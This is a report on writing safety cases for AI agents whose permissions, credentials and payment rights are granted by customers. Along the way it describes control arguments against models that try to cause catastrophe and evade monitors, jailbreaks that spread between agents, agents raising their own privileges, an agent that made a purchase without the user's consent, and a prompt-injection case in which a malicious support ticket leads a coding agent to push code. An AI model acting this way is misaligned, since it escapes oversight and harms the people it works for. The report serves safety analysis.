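# Safety cases for AI agents whose permissions are set by customers

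## What a safety case claims, and who decides what an agent can reach

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the method was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies that train the most capable AI models have since adopted it, mostly to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Some of these models are sold as agents, with software that lets them take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The argument is harder to make for an agent because the customer decides much of what it can reach.

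A hypothetical furniture retailer buys an AI assistant for its programmers and office staff. In the first week, the head of engineering creates an access token for the company's code repositories, where its software is kept. To avoid having to do this again, she lets the token cover every repository and allow changes. A systems administrator adds a key to the retailer's cloud account so that the assistant can start test servers. A month later, someone in the office gets tired of copying order forms by hand and gives the assistant a company payment card. The AI company made none of these three decisions. It built software that can accept such credentials and may have advised caution, but it may well not know that the card exists.

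The AI company in this story is the developer, which trains the model and writes the safety case. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, connects it to tools and supplies its credentials. The office worker is a user, a person who gives the agent tasks and may approve its actions or grant it further access. Users matter because their choices may change what an agent can reach after the deployer has set it up. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, also looked at five commercial agents and found that most let users adjust permissions after first granting them. The usual alternative to constant permission requests was an AI guardrail, which users could not always control.

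*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. It concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe. A safety case, however, normally has a single author.

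### What the document has to contain

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their sample objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The reader is to presume the system unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise.

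The scope is the difficult part of a safety case for agents. It states the conditions under which the argument holds, and Buhl and colleagues note that for frontier models its key elements include who can access the model and in what ways. For agents, what the model can access once a customer has connected it matters at least as much. An older definition from safety engineering, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, asks for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A jet engine has a known airframe and known limits of speed and altitude, but a general-purpose agent has no single application and has as many operating environments as it has customers. Buhl and colleagues accept this for frontier AI, and expect that the relevant context will often be widespread use by many people in open-ended ways. That is reasonable, but it means that whoever writes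 the case has to describe an environment that other people are still building.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types and illustrates them with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he could take the diamond but is not a person who steals. In a deference argument, the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure, and the owner has grounds to believe it. For AI, the one vouching is another AI system that is at least as credible as a human decision-maker. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types in this order as models become more powerful.

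An agent's access mainly affects inability and control arguments, and the exact wording of those arguments matters. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic deployment setting. Clymer and colleagues include settings where the model runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources.

1. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the strategies that a model or its users could pursue if the model were free of all restrictions, for example if anyone could download it.
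2. The team designs proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins chosen so that a model which fails them could not carry out the real strategies.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks, which means training it further on examples of success, and shows that it still fails.
4. The developer then argues that fine-tuning would have brought out a hidden ability, that the model will not acquire the ability during the period of deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers and the model itself.

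Nothing on this list concerns what customers do. This makes the argument attractive because the developer can gather nearly all the evidence in-house.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might do harm if left unrestricted, but claims that it cannot do so given "control measures put in place by the developer". Such measures include monitoring the model and isolating it, so that it can interact with the world only through a few closely watched channels. Here the red team tries to get around the measures, assuming pessimistically that some models and some users are pursuing their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. The developer must also secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since anyone who stole them could run the model without the measures.

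Inability arguments are getting harder to make. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that people make such an argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe, and it advises less confidence as the results approach the danger thresholds. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues could call the systems of the time utterly incapable of catastrophe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents in this year's Hugging Face incident. A developer that can no longer argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe will look for another argument, and a readily available one is that the system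 will not have the opportunity.

### Why a claim about customers is neither inability nor control

Suppose tests suggest that the model inside the retailer's assistant could do enormous damage if it had a large enough budget and access to enough systems. The developer answers that no customer will give it that much money and access.

This is not an inability argument, because the model could do the damage in a setting with more access. The developer might object that such a setting is not "realistic" if no customer ever grants that access. The objection has some merit, since nobody asks a developer to rule out a world in which governments give a model control of their treasuries. But an inability argument rests on tests of the model. If "realistic" means "what customers in fact permit", the argument rests instead on facts about customers, which no test of the model can supply.

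It is not a control argument either. One short summary by Clymer and colleagues mentions only "existing control measures", which could include the customers' own limits. But their fuller statement names the developer, and there is a practical reason to keep to that wording. A developer's red team can attack a sandbox that the developer runs, but not the spending limit on a card it has never heard of, or the access rules in a hundred thousand cloud accounts belonging to other people. Those limits may be excellent, but the developer cannot test them, repair them, or find out when somebody lifts one. The developer is therefore claiming that a capable agent it does not contain is safe because customers leave nothing within its reach that it could use to do serious harm.

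A statement about what agents will be able to reach can be called an access assumption when the safety case relies on it. Clymer and colleagues build a safety case in six steps, and access assumptions belong in the third, which they give rather little detail. The developer defines the whole system and the deployment decision, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its deployment assumptions, divides the system into smaller subsystems, assesses each subsystem, and then assesses what the subsystems might do together. The third step covers claims about the setting. The overview's two examples are that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.

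The second example closely resembles the retailer's case. It is a prediction that other companies will follow a rule the developer wrote, although they have the power to break it. Clymer and colleagues explain the step in detail only for the theft of weights. That claim depends on how capable the thieves are and how good the developer's security is, and it is fairly easy to assess because outside auditors can attack that security and report the results. The paper offers no similar procedure for the terms of service, and it is not obvious what one would look like. Someone would have to examine every customer rather than one company, unless a limit in the software made the customers' compliance unnecessary.

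A second difficulty is that Clymer and colleagues reserve this step for claims that do not depend on how the AI systems behave, and an access assumption partly does. The agent asks for permissions as it works, and the user grants or refuses them. An agent that asks often, or explains persuasively why it needs the administrator's role, will end up with more access than one that makes do with what it has. So the developer cannot settle the assumption before assessing the model, because the model's behaviour affects whether the assumption stays true.

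The claim also covers every customer at once. If each of *n* customers has an independent chance *p* of granting dangerous access, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* is one in 100,000, the chance is about 10 per cent with 10,000 customers and about 63 per cent with 100,000. Clymer and colleagues consider the same formula for the chance that at least one of many subsystems causes a disaster, but reject it as too simple, partly because developers see failed attempts and react. It is too simple here as well, because customers copy one another's set-ups, so their choices are not independent, and because dangerous access does not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. But the risk still grows with the number of customers, and showing that nearly all of them are careful is not enough, because the safety case must also cover any who are not.

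### Affordances, permissions and credentials

This report has so far used "access" for several things that a safety case has to distinguish. The most useful division comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems without waiting for agreement on which capabilities are dangerous and at what level, so they focused on three factors outside the model.

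The deployment context is what people use the system for and the environment they use it in. An army that uses a model to transcribe archive documents runs a different risk from one that uses the same model to pick targets, although both environments are military. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as a browser, a terminal or a bank connection. Permissions are authorisations to use those affordances in a given way, for instance to read but not to write.

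A system can have an affordance without the matching permission, or the reverse. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a social media site. A system may be able to open and read the site but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. The second combination is the more dangerous one for a safety case, because the unused permission looks harmless in a review but becomes usable when someone else, perhaps in a different department, connects the system to the site.

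Stix and colleagues describe a permission in terms of whether the system's developers enable it to use its capabilities, which does not fit agents sold to the public. At the retailer, the developer enabled very little, and the head of engineering, the administrator and the office worker granted most of the permissions. The same report gives sound advice to restrict every permission to the minimum that the task needs (the rule of least privilege), but the people who would have to follow it have a job to finish and do not read safety cases.

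The retailer's assistant also shows the need for a third term, "credential", which means a key, token or password that lets an agent act on a system. A credential often gives the agent more access than anyone intended.

| | Repository token | Cloud key | Payment card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The company's source code | The company's cloud account | Card payments |
| Permission the retailer has in mind | Change the code of the web shop | Start and stop test servers | Buy office supplies |
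| What the credential allows | Changes to every repository | Whatever the administrator's role allows, perhaps including the creation of new keys | Any purchase up to the card's limit |
| Who decided | Head of engineering | Systems administrator | Office worker |

A safety case about catastrophe must use the third row. Inability and control arguments both assume a model that tries to do harm, and such a model would not keep to the uses the retailer intended. Even well-meaning agents overstep. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's consent, although the user had asked only for the cheapest option and OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before a purchase. They rightly class the episode as a minor deviation, far below a loss of control, but it shows that an instruction is a poor substitute for a limit. The cloud key deserves particular attention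 because granting it may also give the agent permissions that nobody chose to grant. As Stix and colleagues point out, an agent that can create accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

Finer permissions help limit what an agent can reach. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions as narrow as a single operation, such as read-only access to specific rows of a database, and, where the stakes are high, access that lasts only as long as the task. It also warns of the "confused deputy", an agent with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them, so a list of who holds each credential does not establish who can make use of it.

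### The view from the buyer's side

Barrett and colleagues found the same gap from the customer's side. Over twelve weeks, a team of four worked through a decision for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had already made a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. The team tried to reuse it the way a car maker reuses the safety documents for a part bought from a supplier.

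Google DeepMind's argument that scheming could not lead to severe harm in deployments inside Google did not transfer to RobotCorp. The reviewers took "severe" to mean more than a billion dollars, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below ten million. Several objections to the case were also unanswered. The most important problem was that the argument was labelled an inability argument but relied on the quality of oversight within Google. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it was arguably a control case, and that a customer who buys the AI does not get the oversight that made the claim true. RobotCorp had to draw its own boundary around the model, the software that runs it and the permissions RobotCorp gives it, and make its own case for that configuration.

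RobotCorp is hypothetical, and Barrett had led the earlier review of Google's case, so this is not independent evidence of how buyers fare. But the argument is a logical one that doesn't depend on field evidence, and it also applies to the retailer. Google DeepMind could inspect and tighten the internal restrictions it relied on, whereas a developer that relies on customers to limit its agents' access to money, systems and credentials is relying on restrictions inside organisations it has never inspected.

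Makers of industrial components routinely vouch for a part under stated assumptions about its use, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. But those makers usually sell a part with a narrow function to an engineer who has to read the manual. An agent becomes more useful with each added permission, and its customers may grant that permission with a click in the middle of a working day. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can credibly claim a limit on what its agent can reach when customers set that limit.

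## Stating the access claim so that it can be checked

A developer that wants to rely on limited access might write in its safety case that customers will not give its agents significant financial resources. A reviewer could not check this claim because it does not specify how much money counts as significant, whether the amount applies to each agent or to all of them together, how long the claim holds, or what prevents a customer from giving agents more.

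To make the access claim checkable, the developer names the harm, lists the access an agent would need to cause it, states which parts of that access it assumes agents will lack, and labels each assumption by who makes it true.

### From a harm to a list of assumptions

The harm is one of the unacceptable outcomes already listed in the safety case, and it must be concrete enough to reason backwards from. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, which covers cyberattacks, goes from risk models (accounts of how a harm could come about) to proxy tasks, then to the settings in which the developer tests the model, and then to the results. An access claim also starts from risk models, but it specifies what the AI model would have to get hold of to cause the harm, whereas a capability test is about what the model would have to be able to do.

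Suppose the harm is an attack that shuts down a country's card payments for several days, and a red team finds two ways agents could cause it. Agents could attack from outside if they had the ability to run code, an open internet connection, and about $20 million for servers and stolen passwords. Or a single agent with an administrator's credential at a payment processor could sabotage the system from within, at almost no cost.

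An agent cannot use a route if it lacks any one thing the route requires, so the developer only has to claim that agents lack at least one item on every route. Code execution and internet access are poor candidates for the item to withhold, since customers buy agents to run code and use the internet. The remaining options are money on the outside route and the credential on the inside route. A developer that limits only money leaves the inside route open, however good its evidence about money is.

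The claim about money might then read: "For six months after release, agents running on this model will not be able to spend a combined $20 million without human approval." A reviewer can try to disprove that. The figure may not hold for a more capable model, which might break into systems for which a weaker one would have had to buy passwords. Buhl and colleagues include a buffer in their sample safety case for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and they require a new case once improvements exceed it. An access claim can have a buffer too. If the red team's estimate is $20 million, the developer might promise to reopen the case when its agents can spend $5 million.

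The developer is also a poor judge of whether its list of routes is complete. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the safety case. The term comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft. For an access claim, the outside team would look for routes that remain open even if all the developer's assumptions hold.

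### Who makes each assumption true

From the label on an assumption, a reviewer can see how it might fail and what evidence to ask for.

| Label | What makes the assumption true | How it fails | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced by the developer | Software that the deployer, the user and the agent cannot override | A bug, or a way around the limit | Results of attempts to break the limit |
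| Required of the deployer | A condition of use that the deployer has accepted | The deployer forgets, misreads or ignores it | A named person's confirmation, with spot checks |
| Merely expected | Customers' habits and interests | Customers behave differently | Data on what customers grant |

The same assumption can need a different label in each setting. For example, a safety case might assume that an agent may spend no more than $5 without approval. In the developer's own product, software may block any further payment. A company that calls the model through the developer's API (application programming interface) may have promised in a contract to keep to the limit. Someone who runs the model on another firm's platform may never have heard of the limit. The safety case should then give all three labels and the number of deployments under each.

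Developers will be tempted to pick a stronger label than the facts support. If the customer can change a default setting, that default is only an expectation. A rule in the terms of service that no deployer has to confirm is closer to an expectation than to a requirement. If a customer could make an assumption false without the developer's knowledge, the developer is not enforcing it.

Adding more conditions doesn't necessarily help. If each deployer has an independent 99 per cent chance of meeting each of ten conditions, about one deployer in ten will break at least one. Vague conditions are worse, because a deployer that has to provide "appropriate oversight" may sincerely believe that it does even when it doesn't.

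### Typical, maximum and combined access

A claim about the amount of access can describe what most agents have, the most that any single agent has, or what all of them have together. The inside route in the invented example needs only one agent with the wrong credential, so the maximum matters there. The outside route needs $20 million, which hardly any single agent will have, so the combined amount matters. Typical access doesn't show whether agents could take either route, although it's the figure that a developer can most easily collect and will most want to quote.

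Each of these amounts should include any access the agent could gain by using the permissions it has been granted. An agent that can read an employee's email can reach every service that resets passwords by email. An agent with a company payment card can open accounts with suppliers that sell on credit, so the card's limit does not cap its spending. To estimate reachable access, the developer starts with the permissions on record, adds whatever the agent could obtain by using them, and repeats this step with the additions until it finds nothing new.

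How much access an agent can reach with a given set of permissions depends on its skill. A weak model with a cloud key may never discover that the key can create other keys, while a strong one may check within a minute. A list of permissions therefore can't establish reachable access on its own. The developer also needs a red team that gives the model typical sets of credentials and tries to reach as much as possible with them.

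### Two million deployments

Once the developer has sorted its deployments into configurations, meaning groups with the same access, it can calculate expected harm as a weighted sum:

expected harm per deployment = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *s* is a configuration's share of all deployments, and *r* is its risk, meaning the expected harm from one such deployment over the period of the claim. Expected harm is the chance of each possible harm times its size, added up over all possible harms. Multiplying the formula's result by the number of deployments gives the expected harm for all of them.

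In this invented example, a developer has 2,000,000 deployments and wants to know how many let an agent make payments without restriction.

| Where the agents run | Deployments | Label of the payment limit | Share with unrestricted payment rights | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | 1,400,000 | Enforced | None | 0 |
| Contracted API customers | 580,000 | Required | 0.2% | 1,160 |
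| Where the developer cannot see | 20,000 | Merely expected | 5% | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | | 0.108% | 2,160 |

If each of the 2,160 deployments that do not restrict payments can reach $50,000, together they can reach $108 million. That is over five times what the outside attack needs, and 400 of them would be enough to fund it. The developer could obscure this total by truthfully writing that more than 99.8 per cent of deployments restrict payments, or that average access across all 2,000,000 is $54 per deployment.

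A rare configuration can dominate the sum if its risk is high enough to outweigh its rarity. A configuration with share *s* contributes more than all the others together if its risk is more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times their average. For a share of 0.108 per cent, that is about 925 times. Suppose every other deployment can spend up to $5 without approval over the six months. An unrestricted agent, which can spend $50,000, then has 10,000 times as much money available, and the 2,160 exceptions account for about 92 per cent of what all the agents can spend. Harm may well grow faster than the amount spent, because some $50,000 purchases cannot be split into $5 ones.

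The estimate is also weakest for the 20,000 deployments that the developer cannot see. They make up 1 per cent of all deployments but 46 per cent of the estimated exceptions, and the 5 per cent rate used for them is little more than a guess. If their rate matched that of the API customers, the total would fall from $108 million to $60 million. If it were 10 per cent, the total would rise to $158 million. Better sampling could narrow the range for the API customers but would do little for deployments that the developer cannot sample.

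These unseen deployments also deserve a higher *r* than API customers with the same payment rights. Where a developer can watch, a failed attempt at a catastrophe may serve as a warning. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one serious attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

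Suppose, again with invented figures, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 9 per cent chance of being caught. The chance that one succeeds before any is caught is then 10 per cent. If the developer can't see the attempts, the chance of catching one falls towards zero, and eventual success becomes nearly certain provided the attempts continue. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not independent, because AI systems that fail unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time.

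### When copies fail together

The weighted sum is an average, so it is the same whether agents fail separately or all at once. Suppose each of the 2,160 unrestricted agents has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing its money during the six months. If the agents fail independently, about two of them will misuse their money, and the chance that more than ten will is roughly one in 60,000. But if they share a hidden flaw, there may instead be a one in 1,000 chance that all 2,160 misuse their money together. The expected amount of misused money is $108,000 in both cases, but the shared flaw could cause $108 million to be misused at once.

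Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2003), an edition of the European standard for railway signalling electronics, defines it as "failure common to items which are intended to be independent". Agents that run on one model are hardly independent, because they have the same weights. An input that makes one of them misbehave will probably make many others misbehave too.

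Clymer and colleagues describe several ways this could lead to a catastrophe. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its rules, could instruct each agent to pass it on to others. Many agents could act at once, so that the developer has no failed attempt to learn from. Agents could also pool what they know and succeed at something none could do alone. This last risk does not appear in the *r* of any single configuration, so the developer has to add it to the sum separately.

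Clymer and colleagues suggest four claims a developer could make to address the threat of spreading jailbreaks: that users cannot keep trying until a jailbreak works, that different AI systems have different weaknesses, that the developer monitors and restricts communication between them, and that it can quarantine any that misbehave. For agents sold to others, the claim about different weaknesses is hard to make when all of them run on one model. The claim about communication is weak where agents can reach one another through customers' own email and chat systems. Quarantine is more promising because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can stop serving it, though it may not be able to do so for the 20,000 deployments it cannot see.

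### How other industries vouch for a part

Makers of components have the same problem on a smaller scale. A microcontroller maker does not know which cars its chips will end up in, or whether they will operate the brakes or the windows. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains how ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, deals with this. The company may develop its product as a "safety element out of context". It makes an informed guess at what the car will need from the part and records this as "assumed safety requirements". It also lists "assumptions of use", the conditions that the installer must meet. Both go into a safety manual, and the company's safety case for the part holds only if the installer meets those conditions.

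The integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, must then check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that its system meets the assumptions of use. If the requirements don't match, it must add safety measures or choose another part. If it departs from the manual, it must justify that within its own project. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a page from the chip maker's safety manual, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

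Integrators have good reasons to take this seriously. ZVEI notes that most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance with ISO 26262, although the standard is not a law. An assessor with some independence from the development team judges the safety case, and car makers face claims for damages if they can't show that they worked to the state of the art. Even so, ZVEI warns that companies easily overlook the effort of integrating such a part when they consider using it.

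ISO 26262 also has a rule for the functions in a general-purpose component that the integrator does not need, which are common. The integrator may leave them in place if it can make sure they stay inactive. Any given customer will not need most of what a general-purpose agent can do. The furniture retailer's office needed an assistant that copies order forms, and the one it got can also write software and negotiate by email. Under a rule like the car industry's, the retailer would have to show that the assistant's other abilities stay switched off.

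Railways divide the safety argument into levels. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* describes the three kinds of safety case in the 1998 version of the railway standard EN 50129. A generic product case shows that a product is safe in a variety of applications, a generic application case shows that it is safe in one class of applications, and a specific application case covers a single installation. A case for new signals at one junction could refer to a case for using a certain points machine (the motor that moves the rails) at junctions of that type, which refers to the case for the machine itself.

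The conditions that one safety case places on the next are known as safety-related application conditions. The 1998 version reserved part of every safety case for evidence that the system met the conditions set by other safety cases. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the edition published this May, has a clause on managing these conditions, with a sample template for recording them. It has another clause on dependencies between safety cases.

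In these terms, a developer's safety case for an agent is a generic product case, and there is usually no specific application case to connect it to. The middle level may be the most useful to copy. A developer could write one case for agents that only edit code in a single repository, another for agents that answer customers' questions, and none for agents with unrestricted payment rights. The developer would then have far fewer configurations to justify.

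Aviation reached a similar solution through software. Modern aircraft can run many functions on one shared computing system, which engineers can configure in many ways. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) notes that justifying every configuration would cost too much, while justifying only one would lose the flexibility that made the design attractive. He proposes safety cases made of modules, each with an interface that states what the module establishes, what evidence and context it uses, and what it needs from other modules. When two modules fit together, the engineers record the agreement as a contract. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues refined such contracts in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, after a case study in the avionics industry.

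The contract exists partly to prevent what Kelly describes as safety objectives "falling down the cracks", when each side assumes that the other is dealing with a hazard and neither is. This can easily happen with agents. The developer may expect the retailer to limit the payment card, while the retailer expects a reputable AI company not to sell a product that could misuse the card.

All three methods rely on an integrator that the maker can identify, a company that knows what it is building, receives the list of conditions, confirms each one and can refuse the part. The mass market for agents has no equivalent. The office worker who enters a card number is in effect integrating a safety-critical component, but nobody has given her a list of conditions or will ask whether she met them. The configuration may also change again the following week, whereas a car maker does not let drivers modify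 the brakes.

Some customers could fill the role. In the invented example, the 580,000 API deployments belong to customers with contracts, and a developer could refuse to turn on payments until a named person at the customer has confirmed the conditions. This might work about as well for large firms as it does for car makers. A small firm may confirm the conditions without checking them. RobotCorp's single decision took a team twelve weeks, and few buyers of a coding assistant will put in that much effort.

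### Worst plausible access or expected access

If no integrator confirms the conditions, the developer must either assume the worst plausible access and show that the system is safe even then, or assume the access it expects customers to grant and justify that expectation. The choice makes a large difference in the invented example. If all 600,000 deployments without an enforced limit had unrestricted payment rights, they could reach $30 billion, nearly 280 times the $108 million in the estimate.

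The best reason to use the worst case is that some of the people who choose the access may be malicious. An attacker will deliberately pick the most dangerous configuration and grant the agent all the access he can, whereas the weighted sum treats configurations as though customers chose them at random. Control arguments, as Clymer and colleagues define them, already assume such users. A worst-case argument also remains true when customers grant more access, and it requires no data about them.

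But a worst-case assumption can make the safety case useless. Given unlimited access, a sufficiently capable model will look dangerous whatever the developer does about permissions. The case would then be no stronger for a developer that enforces limits on 1,400,000 deployments than for one that enforces none. The definition of a safety case also favours assuming expected access, since Buhl and colleagues note that the scope may include assumptions about how people will use the system. If the objective is stated as a probability, the developer must also estimate how common the dangerous configurations are.

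But such an objective is very hard to meet with data about customers. Buhl and colleagues give a sample limit of one in ten million per year for an event with mass deaths. If the 2,160 unrestricted agents were the only source of that risk and failed independently, each would need a yearly chance of causing such an event below about one in 22 billion. If they always failed together, a chance of one in ten million would be enough, but no survey of customers could establish that either. The evidence would have to come from the model or from enforced limits.

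The choice should therefore depend on the harm. Expected access is reasonable for losses that add up gradually, such as mistaken purchases or deleted files, because the average is informative and the developer can correct its estimate as complaints come in. For a catastrophe that one deployment or a coordinated group could cause, the developer should rely fully on enforced limits and assume the worst plausible access everywhere else. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for more severe outcomes.

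The developer then needs to put a number on "plausible" and give a reason for it. It might allow for unrestricted payment rights in 1 per cent of API deployments and a quarter of those it cannot see, which gives 10,800 deployments and $540 million. It should be able to tell a reviewer why the figure isn't 2 per cent. In this example the agents could pay for the $20 million attack on any of these assumptions. With a $5 limit on all the others, the claim would hold only if the number of unrestricted deployments fell from 2,160 to below 200, or one in 10,000. The developer would have to show this for the 20,000 deployments it cannot see as well.

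## Finding out what access customers grant

In the invented example, 0.2 per cent of contracted deployments and 5 per cent of the unseen ones let an agent make payments without restriction. A developer with a real product would have to measure those shares, which requires knowing which credentials each agent holds, what they allow, and whether a person has to approve their use. Most of this information is in customers' systems. The public studies of 2026 mostly measure related things, such as which tools agents call or how often people approve an action. A developer who cites them in a safety case has to infer what agents could have done from what they did.

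### Records from the developer's own products

A developer can see the most when it runs the whole product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and traffic from the company's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can link requests together and follow a session from start to finish.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. A safety case that counts the approval prompt as a restriction should therefore assume that experienced users do much of their work without the prompt.

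Anthropic interprets the change more favourably. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This kind of oversight is reasonable for code, which people can test and undo. It is much less reassuring for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

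In the same records, when Claude Code stopped work on its own, it did so 12 per cent of the time to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Anthropic's post gives no figure for how often users granted these requests. The company could presumably count this, and the figure would be more useful for an access claim than most of those in the study.

Session records still don't show everything an agent could reach. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the agent tools and often runs on the employee's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which evaluates software for finding unapproved agents on company machines, quotes a warning from documentation that such a server "runs with your user account permissions". If the agent opened three files, the session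 record lists only those, even though the employee's account may be able to open 300,000.

Customers' own records also have gaps. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Compliance API now gives companies transcripts of Claude Code sessions, but not local configurations or the activity of other companies' models. In July, Assodigitale's *Anthropic* noted that neither the Compliance API nor formal audit logs yet covered Claude Cowork. This gap matters for access claims because Cowork extends agents beyond programming to people like the retailer's office worker.

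A developer with excellent records can also publish a figure that doesn't measure the access customers grant. Microsoft (2026) says that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with tools that require little or no programming. The figure comes from Microsoft's own product data for November 2025, according to *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags behind* (Singh, 2026). It measures adoption, so a company with one agent that summarises meetings counts the same as a company with a thousand agents that pay invoices.

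### What API traffic shows

When a customer builds its own agent on a developer's API, each request normally includes a description of the tools the agent may use. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The customer's software then calls the tool, using a key that the developer never receives. If the furniture retailer built an agent with a tool for paying suppliers, the developer could see the tool's description and the amount of each proposed payment, but not the limit on the card or whether the retailer's software rejects payments above $100.

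Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one from its context. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent).

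These numbers are informative about ordinary use but are a poor basis for a claim about maximum or combined access. The sample consists of calls, whereas the weighted sum in a safety case needs shares of deployments. A coding agent that edits files all day therefore counts far more heavily in the sample than an agent that makes one large transfer a month. The sample also doesn't distinguish an agent that could do something irreversible but hasn't yet from one that can't. The 0.8 per cent describes how agents used their access, so customers could double their agents' spending limits without changing it.

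Anthropic reports several other limits. It can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't tell how an agent combines its tools. It also can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders are executed, and it believes that many of the most alarming calls come from security tests. Claude often identified human involvement where there was none, and it may have missed real safeguards outside the context it could read. To protect privacy, the analysis drops any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers. This has little effect on an estimate of typical access, but it removes the rare configurations that could account for most of the risk.

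An agent's work also passes through several companies, each of which holds part of the record. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, describes a coding agent that reads a support ticket containing malicious instructions and then uploads a change to GitHub with the programmer's token. The harness (the software that runs the agent) receives the instruction, the MCP server receives a token, and GitHub records a programmer uploading code. The article adds that in the monitored organisations, 60 per cent of Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents contacted two or more outside providers within a month, and 47 per cent contacted three or more. It does not identify the company that did the monitoring, the number of agents or the month, and the original study has not been found, so a safety case should not rely on these figures. Even if they are correct, they do not show what the agents were allowed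 to do at those providers.

Some traffic never reaches the developer's own servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' models through their cloud platforms, and how much a developer learns about those customers depends on its agreement with the platform. Customers can also run more of the agent themselves. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's agent service in which the customer runs the harness and keeps the credentials and session history. This is probably more secure for the customer, since fewer outsiders hold its credentials, but it leaves the developer with less evidence and can make the safety case harder to support.

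### What longer data retention buys

A developer can study past requests only if it has kept them. Some business customers choose zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers after processing them. Harmonic Security's *Security Lessons from Claude Code's First Year* advises companies to turn it on, but warns that providers reserve the right to keep data their safety systems flag.

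Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk report. An attacker can split a campaign into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic says attackers have used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

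For an access claim, stored requests would let a developer add up the payments that one customer's agents request over a month. They would also let it measure access that it hadn't thought to track. Suppose the red team discovers a new route to the payments attack that needs a tool for changing suppliers' bank details. With 30 days of requests on file, the developer can count how many deployments had such a tool last month, even if it wasn't counting those tools at the time.

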